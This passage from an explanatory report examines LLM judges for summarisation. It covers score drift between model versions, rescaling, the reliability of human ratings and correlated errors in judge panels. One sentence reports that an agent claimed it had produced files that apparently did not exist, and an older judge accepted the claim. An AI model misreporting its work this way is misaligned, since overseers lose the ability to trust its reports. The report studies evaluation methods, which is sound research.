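| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The average score is a poor guide to how the scores have changed. It stays the same when the order changes, even though four of the ten pairs of summaries are reversed. It rises by one point both when every score rises by the same amount and when the judge gives every summary a 7.

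Rescaling works only when the new judge shifts the scores but keeps the summaries in the same order. If every score has risen by one point, the researcher can add one point to the old scores and compare them with the new ones. If the order has changed, the researcher has to score the old summaries again with the new judge. If the new judge gives every summary a 7, its scores contain no information about which summaries are better, and the researcher shouldn't use it with that prompt.

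Zhang and Yang describe the difference with a simple model of how a judge arrives at a score:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of the text on one criterion, and each w is the weight of that criterion. Changing b makes the judge more lenient or stricter overall, and the function g converts the total into a score, never giving a higher total a lower score. A different b moves all scores together, but different weights can change how the texts rank. If g becomes almost flat, very different totals get the same score.

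The whale summary shows why rescaling can't undo a change in the weights. Suppose it deserves a 5 for fluency and a 1 for consistency, and another summary deserves a 4 for both. If the old judge gives fluency a weight of ¾ and consistency a weight of ¼, both summaries get a 4. If the new judge swaps the weights, the whale summary gets a 2 and the other still gets a 4. A rule for converting old scores to new ones would have to turn a 4 into a 2 for the whale summary and leave it at 4 for the other, which it can't do from the score alone.

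The weighting model is a simplification. Zhang and Yang can observe how the scores changed but not the weights, and a new version of the judge may also assess the criteria differently.

### Three upgrades tested on research proposals

Zhang and Yang compared three pairs of open models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. The models in each pair are the same size, except that Gemma 4 is slightly larger than Gemma 3. They fixed the exact weights of every model so that no model could change unnoticed during the study.

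The judges rated 348 proposals based on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, for which human reviewers had scored the soundness of the research. Of these, 48 formed a constructed test set of 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 others. The remaining 300, the wider pool, were chosen without regard to their flaws.

The shifts in the table are in standard deviations. For Qwen, a third of a standard deviation is roughly half a point.

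| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the constructed set | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the wider pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (may be zero) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Kendall's tau, old against new version | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
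| Kendall's tau, two runs of the old version | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Kendall's tau, two runs of the new version | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The scores came closest to all moving together with Qwen. A straight-line conversion that Zhang and Yang fitted to 40 or more proposals from the pool typically removed about three-quarters of the difference in average score. But even a conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. Much of that variation was probably random, because the change in a single proposal's score was hardly repeatable in a second run.

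Replacing Gemma with its new version changed the order of the proposals. The new version scored the third that reviewers had rated lowest 0.80 standard deviations lower, but scored the middle third 0.20 higher and the top third 0.43 higher. These differences nearly cancel in the average. They were also repeatable, so averaging several runs would not remove them.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, so two proposals chosen at random were tied 86% of the time. The 59% change in the top 30% is less certain because, with so many ties, membership of the top group depends on how the researchers break them. A later analysis in the same paper implies a change of about 34% for Mistral, and about 52% instead of 39% for Gemma.

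Two runs of the new Mistral version agreed with each other more than two runs of the old one did (a tau of 0.76, compared with 0.34), so the upgrade would have looked like an improvement by that measure alone.

Zhang and Yang tested a common belief that newer judges are stricter, and their results contradict it. They also tested two pairs of hosted models on the constructed set. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more lenient than its cheaper V4 Flash by 0.42 standard deviations. Five comparisons are too few to show which direction is more common.

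The constructed set did not reliably predict the size of the shift. It overstated the shift for Gemma but understated the shift between the GPT models, which was 0.73 on the 220 pool proposals that both versions scored.

### Does the new version simply know more?

A newer model is usually trained on more recent texts, so it may contain information about a proposal that the old one lacks. If that explains the different scores, giving both models the same information should bring their scores closer together.

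Zhang and Yang added a list of neutral facts about each proposal, such as which datasets the study would use, to the prompts for Qwen and Gemma. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. The results rule out an effect of 0.143 or more.

The researchers also used a placebo, a list of general facts about the research area that revealed nothing about the proposal. It narrowed the gap by 0.17 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma, at least as much as the real facts did. So any small effect the lists had came from adding a list to the prompt, not from its content.

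In another test, the judges received a short description of the proposal's weaknesses, which a model had written from the human reviews. The gap between versions shrank by 0.33 standard deviations for Qwen but only 0.05 for Gemma. A comparison with placebo descriptions initially looked promising, but the result did not replicate with Mistral.

These tests make missing knowledge an unlikely explanation for most of the change, but they don't rule it out. The lists of facts covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had identified, and the descriptions covered 29%, so information chosen by experts might have had a larger effect. Qwen 3.6 also identified 29% of the proposals it was asked about, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5, and the gap between versions was slightly larger for the proposals that Qwen 3.6 recognised. However, those proposals tended to be older and better, which could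 also explain the larger gap.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues' experiment with true and false additions suggested that judges check summaries against what they learned in training as well as against the source document. Having the source should make them rely less on their training, but a newer judge whose training data included the asteroid's name might still accept a statement that an older one flagged as unsupported.

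Zhang and Yang also had another language model compare the old and new versions' explanations. When a proposal's score changed by at least one point, the two explanations were essentially the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In the other cases, the new version usually named different faults. Qwen 3.6 listed more faults than its predecessor but still gave higher scores. No human checked these comparisons, so the percentages are rough.

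### The same judge worked on code

Mistral's scores collapsed, but the new version failed only when it had to turn its assessment into a number. All 252 of its replies in the pool were readable, and it wrote a different explanation for each proposal. When asked to list faults instead of giving a score, it separated sound from flawed proposals better than the old version did.

The wording of the prompt was part of the cause. Zhang and Yang reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and ran both wordings at three temperatures. Across those temperatures, 88% to 90% of the constructed set got the same score with the original wording, compared with 50% to 73% with the new wording. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the spread of the old judge model's scores, so a prompt that works well with one version of a model can fail with the next.

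The researchers then gave all six open models 48 short Python programs to review, half of which contained a deliberate bug. Mistral Small 3.2 was more lenient than 3.1 by 0.79 standard deviations, but its most common score accounted for only 31% of the ratings, and it separated correct from faulty programs almost as well as 3.1 did. Qwen's shift towards leniency was clear on proposals but close to zero on code.

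If the effect of an upgrade can differ this much between proposals and code, neither result predicts what would happen with summaries. A researcher has to test the new judge on summaries, using the study's prompt.

### Which upgrades make a judge more accurate?

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether upgrading a judge brings it closer to human labels. They compared four successive releases of MiniMax (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7) and four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. None of their four datasets contains summaries. In three, the judge chooses between two answers, and in the fourth, it grades answers to technical questions.

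Replacing one MiniMax judge with the next release never made a statistically significant difference. On the datasets with pairs of answers, each replacement changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. Among the Qwen3 models, only the move from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear gain, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, which contains pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%.

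The table shows the accuracy of the smallest and largest Qwen3 models.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences between chatbots) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM (answers to varied instructions) | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict (graded technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The small decline on PandaLM could be due to chance, and so could the larger decline on Judge's Verdict, where the sample had only 200 answers. Still, making the model almost 19 times larger brought no measurable benefit on either dataset.

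Accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a new version of the judge corrects 40 of the old one's mistakes in 1,000 comparisons but makes 40 new ones. Its accuracy is the same, but 80 verdicts are different, and if most of them involve one summarization system, that system's rank may change. The results for MiniMax therefore don't show that its releases are interchangeable.

Larger and newer models were less biased by the order of the answers. On LLMBar, swapping the two answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. MiniMax M2.7, the newest release, was at the upper end of that range. Upgrading reduced this bias, but each pair still needs to be shown in both orders.

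### How much evidence comes from summaries?

Very few studies compare versions of a judge model on summaries. In the most detailed one, from 2023, Shen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 1,200 SummEval summaries by 12 systems. Each model wrote a one-sentence reason and then a score from 1 to 5. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the experts' scores and the number of system pairs, out of 66, for which the judge preferred the same system as the experts.

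| Quality | Correlation, GPT-3.5 | Correlation, GPT-4 | Pairs, GPT-3.5 | Pairs, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.388 | 0.427 | 54 | 55 |
| Consistency | 0.423 | 0.556 | 56 | 53 |
| Fluency | 0.285 | 0.498 | 62 | 60 |
| Relevance | 0.448 | 0.448 | 62 | 56 |

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at rating single summaries, especially for consistency and fluency, but it was no better at ranking systems. On average, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 56 pairs of systems and GPT-3.5 on 58.5, a small difference that could be due to chance. Among the 11 pairs closest in quality, the two models got about seven right.

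Shen and colleagues also checked whether the judges did worse on better systems. They calculated the correlation between judge and experts for each system, then compared it with the system's average expert score. For relevance, GPT-4's agreement with the experts fell almost steadily as the systems improved (a correlation of −0.96), while the pattern was weaker with GPT-3.5 (−0.56). For consistency, the pattern was weaker with GPT-4 (−0.60) than with GPT-3.5 (−0.81).

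Part of this may be an artefact of how little the experts' scores vary. If experts give nearly all of a system's summaries a 5 for consistency, no judge's scores can correlate highly with theirs.

Li provides limited recent evidence that replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash made scores for summaries more lenient by about 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it did for chatbot replies. Cong and colleagues tested 17 judges on SummEval, including small models from the Phi-3 and Phi-4 families, but they report results for the judges as a group, so readers can't tell what changed between the two families.

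Some evidence suggests that rankings of summarisation systems stay similar when a different judge is used, but it doesn't cover changes between versions of the same judge. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) evaluated 28 language models and found that three judges gave significantly correlated rankings. However, such a correlation is possible even if many neighbouring systems swap places.

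Nobody seems to have repeated Zhang and Yang's experiment with summaries. SummEval would be a suitable dataset, since researchers could compare the two versions' scores with each other and with the experts' scores.

### Leaderboards and comparisons over time

Leaderboards often add new systems over months or years. If the judge changes during that time, some systems may rank at the top only because the more lenient version scored them. Suppose system P scores 7.2 with the old judge, and system Q later scores 7.5 with a new judge that gives everything half a point more. Q ranks above P, but the old judge would have given it 7.0.

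*OneDayAgent* (2026) reports a test of software that carries out long tasks. The researchers scored a run with Gemini 3 Pro in March, but they no longer had access to that model in July, so they scored the same run again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score fell from 80.39% to 77.27%. The new judge checked whether the files the software was supposed to produce existed, while the old one had sometimes accepted the software's claim that they did. The lower score is therefore probably more accurate, but anyone comparing it with scores from the old judge would underrate the software.

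A fixed pass mark is especially sensitive to such shifts. In Zhang and Yang's test with a pass mark of 6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 made different accept-or-reject decisions on 32.7% of the proposals. Rescaling the old scores reduced this to 19.1%. Rescaling keeps the proposals in the same order, so it couldn't change which ones were in the top 30%. That group changed by 27.3% between versions, but two runs of GPT-5.5 differed by 18.2%, so only about nine percentage points came from the upgrade.

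Switching to a judge from another company can have a larger effect. When Zhang and Yang compared their six open models across families, the average score shifted by up to 1.6 standard deviations, and 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed.

Some rankings barely change when the judge is replaced. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) regraded nine models' answers to cybersecurity tasks, replacing GPT-5.4 as judge with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, no model's score moved by more than 0.22 percentage points, and the ranking was almost identical. Cybersecurity questions often have a definite answer, so the verdict depends little on the judge's own standards. Checking a summary for a wrong date is similar, but rating its coherence or relevance, like assessing a proposal, depends more on those standards.

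### Should researchers keep an old judge or adopt a better one?

A researcher can avoid version drift by downloading an open model and using the same copy, software and prompt for years. The scores stay comparable, and other researchers can repeat the study with the same judge. This is the best choice for tracking small changes over time, if the judge is good enough to detect them.

But a frozen judge also keeps its faults, so if it overlooks true statements that the source doesn't support, it will overlook them in every new system's summaries. Summaries have also improved since many of these judges appeared. A judge that could spot the obvious errors of 2019 may miss the subtler ones of 2026, and its scores would then level off even if systems were still improving.

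Of the six open models, Gemma 4 agreed best with the human reviewers about the soundness of proposals. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with theirs, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models, including Gemma 3. Upgrading from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 therefore brought the judge much closer to the reviewers, though the new scores were not comparable with the old ones. Mistral's upgrade also broke comparability, but it made the judge worse.

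A new judge may also have trouble rating old texts if it was trained on better ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested this with models specially trained to judge answers to questions. Judges trained on stronger models' answers rated weaker models' answers about as well as judges trained on the weaker answers did. The mismatch made them less accurate on the weaker answers than on strong ones, but not enough to justify keeping the older judge.

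Researchers who have saved the old summaries and their source documents can score everything again with the new judge, so they don't have to choose between comparability and accuracy. This works even if the new judge ranks the summaries differently. In 2023, Shen and colleagues estimated that scoring 100 summaries with GPT-3.5 cost about two dollars. It took two minutes, while a person would need ten hours. Rescoring is harder for a company that has deleted its users' documents for privacy reasons, or for a leaderboard that stored only the scores.

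For most comparisons of summarisation systems, it is better to use one fixed judge within each comparison and to rescore all the systems when a more accurate judge becomes available. Confirming that the new judge is more accurate requires human ratings, and Zhang and Yang suggest a check of about 200 calls before adopting it. Scoring some summaries with both judges, while the old one is still available, shows how much of an apparent change over time came from the switch.

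## How reliable are the human ratings used as the standard?

People who rate summaries often disagree with one another and overlook errors, and repeating a study sometimes gives different results. Researchers still treat human ratings as the gold standard, or the correct answers, when they test a judge, so they may count a judge as wrong when it is right.

The human raters in SummEval did not reach good agreement, which is usually defined as a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.8. Alpha was 0.492 among the five crowd workers and 0.413 among the three experts in their first round. The experts' alpha rose to 0.713 after their second round.

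The second figure overstates how well three experts agree when they work separately, because by then they could see one another's scores. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores towards the average. They also used a version of alpha that squares each difference, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one, and correcting a few large gaps can raise alpha a lot.

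In the first round, the crowd workers agreed with one another more than the experts did, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts' final scores. One summary of the Buckingham Palace story, which stated that the guard's fall "was caught on a manhole cover", got 2.0 for consistency from the experts and 3.4 from the crowd workers. The summary containing "camera camera camera" got 5.0 for consistency from the experts but only 3.2 from the crowd workers, who seem to have treated clumsy repetition as a factual error.

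Haldar and Hockenmaier recalculated alpha for individual qualities. Agreement among the experts was 0.798 on consistency, 0.588 on fluency and 0.398 on relevance. Agreement among the crowd workers was between 0.48 and 0.51 on every quality, and agreement between the two groups never exceeded 0.247. The highest agreement between a judge and the experts was 0.726, on consistency, not far below the experts' agreement with one another.

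SummEval did not ask its raters to score the same summaries again later, so we don't know how consistent each rater was. Some of the disagreement between two experts may come from each expert being inconsistent. Many studies don't report agreement between raters at all. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey of 135 papers in which only 18% did.

### Errors that human annotators missed

Peisakhovsky and colleagues found many mistakes in an older dataset, DeFacto, when they used it to build FINAL. DeFacto's annotators had labeled summaries as consistent or inconsistent and explained the errors in writing, but only a quarter of the explanations were usable without changes.

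In one example, the source reports that 89 of 157 school closures between 2006 and 2016 were in rural areas. The summary says that "almost half" of closures over the past decade were rural. The annotator rightly objected to "almost half", since the share is 57%, but also objected to "the past decade", which the source supports.

To find errors that the annotators had missed, the researchers prompted a language model to suggest as many as possible and then decided themselves which were real. The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto had marked as consistent, 128 contained errors. The researchers also dropped 181 summaries from the whole collection because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real. Judging by the published totals, 88 of these were among the same 500. That leaves 284 of the 500 (57%) confirmed as consistent.

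Under the old labels, a judge that correctly flagged all 128 would have had each flag counted as a false alarm, while a judge that passed all 500 would have had a perfect score on them.

The new labels are better but not perfect. Two people who checked the same 150 examples agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. The labels still omit any error that both the first annotators and the model missed, which may favour judges that tend to miss the same errors as that model.

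### Repeating a human evaluation

In the ReproNLP projects, research groups repeat published human evaluations. Some repetitions closely match the original results. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which raters picked the most and least informative of four summaries. Each system's score was the share of times it was picked as best minus the share of times it was picked as worst. The top score was 0.26 in the original and 0.25 in the repetition, and the bottom scores were −0.18 and −0.19.

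Other results are less stable. *A Reproduction Study of the Human Evaluation of Role-Oriented Dialogue Summarization Models* (Gao, Ruan and Wan) confirmed four of an earlier study's six conclusions. Agreement among its raters was 0.40, compared with 0.48 in the original.

*Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines three evaluations that two groups had repeated with contradictory results. In one, four people rated summaries of meetings about the design of a remote control, scoring each summary from 1 to 5 for whether it contained the key information. Each of the ten meetings had seven summaries: one by a person, one by a system called HMNet, and five by versions of a system called PGN.

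Huidrom and Belz gave the same task to nine groups of four open models. The table's last column shows the range of the groups' averages.

| Summaries | Original study | First repetition | Second repetition | Groups of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.70 | 2.40 | 4.60 | 4.30–4.78 |
| HMNet | 3.52 | 2.20 | 2.68 | 3.24–4.30 |
| PGN | 2.92 | 2.18 | 1.53 | 3.03–4.13 |
| PGN (DKE) | 3.20 | 2.18 | 1.93 | 3.03–4.08 |
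| PGN (DRD) | 3.15 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 3.12–4.22 |
| PGN (DTS) | 3.05 | 2.28 | 1.85 | 2.95–4.08 |
| PGN (DALL) | 3.33 | 2.53 | 1.85 | 2.77–4.01 |

The second repetition of the human evaluation correlated almost perfectly with the original (0.99), but the first did not (0.01). The LLM judges' scores correlated strongly with the original (0.89 to 0.97) and the second repetition (0.94 to 0.98), but not with the first (−0.15 to 0.06). Huidrom and Belz suspect a fault in the first repetition, such as a programming error that matched scores with the wrong summaries. They propose using LLM judges to check which of two conflicting human evaluations is more likely to be right.

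These correlations depend heavily on the human-written summaries, which scored far above the rest. Without those summaries, recalculating from the published averages lowers the judges' correlation with the original study to between 0.21 and 0.57, and with the second repetition to between 0.54 and 0.84. The two human studies still correlate at 0.88. With only six systems, a correlation below about 0.81 could easily be due to chance. The judges' scores therefore mainly confirm that the human-written summaries were the best, and are much weaker evidence of how the systems rank.

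The nine groups are also not independent, because Huidrom and Belz formed them from only six models and any two groups share at least two.

The other two cases compare even fewer systems. One compares three systems that explain fact-checking verdicts, and two random rankings of three systems match one time in six. The other compares five sets of basketball reports. One repetition gave the template-based reports the best coherence score, although the original study gave them the worst. Huidrom and Belz suggest that a programming error may have reversed the scores.

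Belz and colleagues describe a human evaluation of two summarisation systems that was repeated twice. Raters in the original study and one repetition preferred the same system, but raters in the second repetition preferred the other, with an average rank of 1.46 against 1.49. A correlation across two systems can only be 1 or −1, so this difference of 0.03 was enough to make the second repetition's correlation with the original study −1 instead of 1.

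Belz and colleagues now use language-model judges as a check when repeated human studies give conflicting results. They warn that a human study whose results differ from the judges' is not necessarily faulty, because its raters may have been an unusual group.

### Counting small units of content

Raters can agree much more when they are asked a more exact question. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called RoSE, in which raters check whether a summary contains individual facts instead of scoring it from 1 to 5.

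1. The researchers split a reference summary into small facts, which they call atomic content units.
2. Crowd workers who have passed a test check whether each fact appears in the summary they are rating.
3. The summary's score is the number of facts found divided by the total number of facts.

Suppose the reference is "A white humpback whale appeared near Byron Bay". It contains four facts: a whale appeared, it was white, it was a humpback, and it was near Byron Bay. The summary about the captured whale contains the first and third, so it scores 2/4 = 0.5.

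With this method, the workers' alpha was about 0.75. Workers from the same pool also gave ordinary scores from 1 to 5 for 100 of the articles. Their alpha was only 0.22 for how well a summary covered the article's important content and 0.27 for its similarity to the reference. Because the workers came from the same pool, the higher agreement came from the task rather than from better raters.

Agreement is higher, but the score measures less. The whale summary loses no points for the invented capture, since raters only look for facts from the reference. The reference may also be poor. In SummEval, the experts gave the original human-written summaries an average of only 3.26 for coherence, partly because many were bullet points joined together. Some contained advertising links to other articles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct ratings.

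The choice of method can also reverse a ranking. The table shows average results for four systems and the reference summaries.

| Summaries | Score without seeing the article (1–5) | Score for coverage of the article (1–5) | Share of reference facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 0.268 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 0.295 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | not applicable |

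GPT-3 ranked first when raters scored coverage, but last when they counted how many facts from the reference summaries each summary included. Yet raters liked the reference summaries least.

The first two columns are almost the same, which suggests that raters who were supposed to judge coverage relied partly on what they liked. Across 12 older systems, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.926. Coverage scores also had a correlation of 0.875 with summary length. In a small check of four raters, a rater's coverage scores correlated more strongly with the same rater's scores given without the article (0.404) than with other raters' coverage scores (0.188).

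The choice of human ratings also affects which automatic measure looks best. On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 matched the human ratings far better than ROUGE did. On RoSE's news summaries, G-Eval had a Kendall's tau of 0.274 with the human scores for single summaries, while the simplest version of ROUGE reached 0.468. ROUGE compares a summary with a reference, so it has an advantage when the human scores are also based on a reference.

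### What is the highest score a judge could earn?

The answer depends on why the raters disagree. They may make careless mistakes, understand the criterion differently, or want different things from a summary.

Careless mistakes lower the score of even a perfect judge. If two raters' scores have a correlation of r and their errors are random and independent, the highest correlation that a judge can be expected to reach with the average of k raters is:

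highest correlation = √(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

Averaging the ratings of more people makes the test fairer, because random differences between raters then lower a judge's measured correlation less. If the correlation between two raters is 0.49, a perfect judge would have a correlation of 0.70 with one rater, 0.86 with the average of three and 0.91 with the average of five.

The formula also shows that a judge can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with one another. In this example, a perfect judge correlates at 0.70 with each rater, while the raters correlate at only 0.49 with one another. A judge that also correlates at 0.49 with a single rater is about as accurate as one ordinary rater, provided its errors are unrelated to that rater's.

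Averaging can't remove mistakes that most raters share, just as it can't remove mistakes a judge repeats across runs. Finding such mistakes takes a more careful check, like the one used for FINAL.

Vague criteria cause a different problem, which is that raters can interpret them differently. Suppose a summary is accurate but leaves out an important point. Half of the raters think relevance includes completeness and give the summary a 2, while the others give it a 5. The average is 3.5, a score neither group would choose. Adding raters makes that average more precise but doesn't settle what relevance means. A judge can match one group perfectly and still disagree with the other, so researchers need to define relevance and give the raters and the judge the same definition.

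Careful raters can still disagree because of taste, even when what they are rating is clearly defined. Some readers want a short summary and others want more detail. If 60% of readers prefer the longer of two summaries, a judge that gives one verdict can agree with at most 60% of them. Researchers can address this by asking which summary a particular audience would prefer, or by reporting the share of readers who prefer each one.

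Asking raters to reconsider their scores helps separate these causes, because people usually correct a slip once they notice it. SummEval's experts had the same chance to revise their scores for every quality, yet their final alpha was 0.798 for consistency and 0.398 for relevance. Much of the remaining disagreement about relevance therefore probably comes from the criterion or from taste. This evidence is limited because the experts revisited only large differences and may have changed some scores just to fit in with their colleagues.

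### Are a judge's ratings a better standard?

Faults in human ratings don't show that a judge's ratings are more accurate. In FINAL, the model found errors that people had missed, but people then had to reject its false suggestions to avoid recording errors that didn't exist. Among the judges later tested on FINAL, even the one that found the most errors was wrong about a third of the ones it reported.

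A judge may also share the raters' biases. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may learn to produce what raters like regardless of the task. A judge trained this way might prefer long, polished summaries, as raters do. Its scores would then agree well with the human ratings even if neither measured how well a summary covers the article.

A person can settle a disagreement between an LLM judge and a human label about factual consistency by checking the source document. Checking the document isn't enough to settle a disagreement about relevance, because relevance depends partly on what readers need. An LLM judge that gives a summary the same relevance score every time may still be wrong about what readers want.

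Researchers who correct human labels should check a random sample of the cases in which the judge agrees with the label, as well as those in which it disagrees. If they checked only the disagreements, every correction to a yes/no label would change it to match the judge, so the judge's measured accuracy could only rise. Labels that both the judge and the human rater got wrong would stay in the data. The random sample would show how common those errors are.

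## Can judges be validated without human ratings?

One argument for validating judges without human ratings is that the ratings are expensive. People also disagree about summaries, overlook errors and work slowly, while a judge can rate thousands in a day. On some tasks, a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. Researchers can also run several judges and trust the verdicts they agree on, so human ratings may seem unnecessary.

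In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) report a case of human-level agreement. Their judge, Gemma 4 31B, checked explanations that language models had written for their answers to clinical tasks. It split each explanation into single claims and compared them with a reference, such as a patient's discharge notes, which is much like checking a summary for factual consistency. Two of the researchers labeled samples of the same material without seeing the judge's labels. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

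| What the raters checked | Items | Between the two people | Between judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against an exam case and its explanation | 150 | 0.407 | 0.552 |
| Claims against the patient's documents | 100 | 0.435 | 0.494 |
| Whether two claims contradict each other | 100 | 0.406 | 0.440 |

The last column averages the judge's agreement with each person. In samples this small, a kappa can easily be off by 0.1 or more, so the two smaller differences may be due to chance. Both people were study authors, not independent clinicians.

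In *BriefMe* (2025), a set of tests based on legal briefs, the judge and human assessors rated summaries of legal arguments, and their ratings were then graded for quality. The judge's ratings averaged 4.6, while the human assessors' received between 2.4 and 4.2. But the graders were shown finished ratings instead of rating the summaries independently, which may have inclined them to agree. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. The same effect could have raised the grades of the human ratings too, so it doesn't explain the gap, but it makes the 4.6 weaker evidence that the judge's ratings were correct.

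Jang and colleagues knew that their judge had reached the human level only because two people had labeled 350 items. Their result supports using that judge, with that prompt, on those tasks. A researcher who used no human ratings would have to rely on agreement between judges or assume that a result from one task holds for another.

### Three judges that agree

Suppose three judges label summaries as consistent or inconsistent, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, as it would be for three independent runs of one such judge. If all three make identical errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. The table also includes a panel that makes no errors.

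| Panel | Each judge is right | All three agree | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 52% | 89.6% |
| Identical errors | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Judges that all make the same errors agree on every summary, and so do judges that make no errors. A researcher who has only the verdicts can't tell these panels apart. Choosing the panel that agrees most can also mean choosing a less accurate one. When every judge is right 80% of the time, a panel that agrees on only 52% of the summaries gives more accurate majority verdicts than one that always agrees.

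Partial agreement is just as ambiguous. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time and err independently agree on 68% of the labels (0.8² + 0.2²). Two judges that are each right 60% of the time also agree on 68% if their errors have a correlation of one-third.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if two judges give opposite answers to a yes/no question that has a correct answer, one of them is wrong.

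### How independent are real judges?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much judges share their errors. Nine judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The task resembles checking one sentence of a summary against one sentence of the source. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

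For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if one judge's errors give no information about the other's. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

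For Kohli's panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the nine judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of these labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than the rest, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where the judges disagreed.

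Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because the most common human answer can be a matter of opinion. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes. Human errors are also correlated, though less strongly. Kohli estimates that ten people provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

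Two other studies found a similar loss of independence. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten open-weight judges choose between pairs of answers.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
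| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

None of these tasks is summarisation, so the figures may differ for a panel rating summaries. Still, a researcher who counts every vote as independent evidence will be overconfident. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, treating the votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85, so the margin of error should have been about 1.7 times as wide.

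Choosing judges from different companies makes their errors only a little less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a smaller difference, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

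### Is a panel better than one judge?

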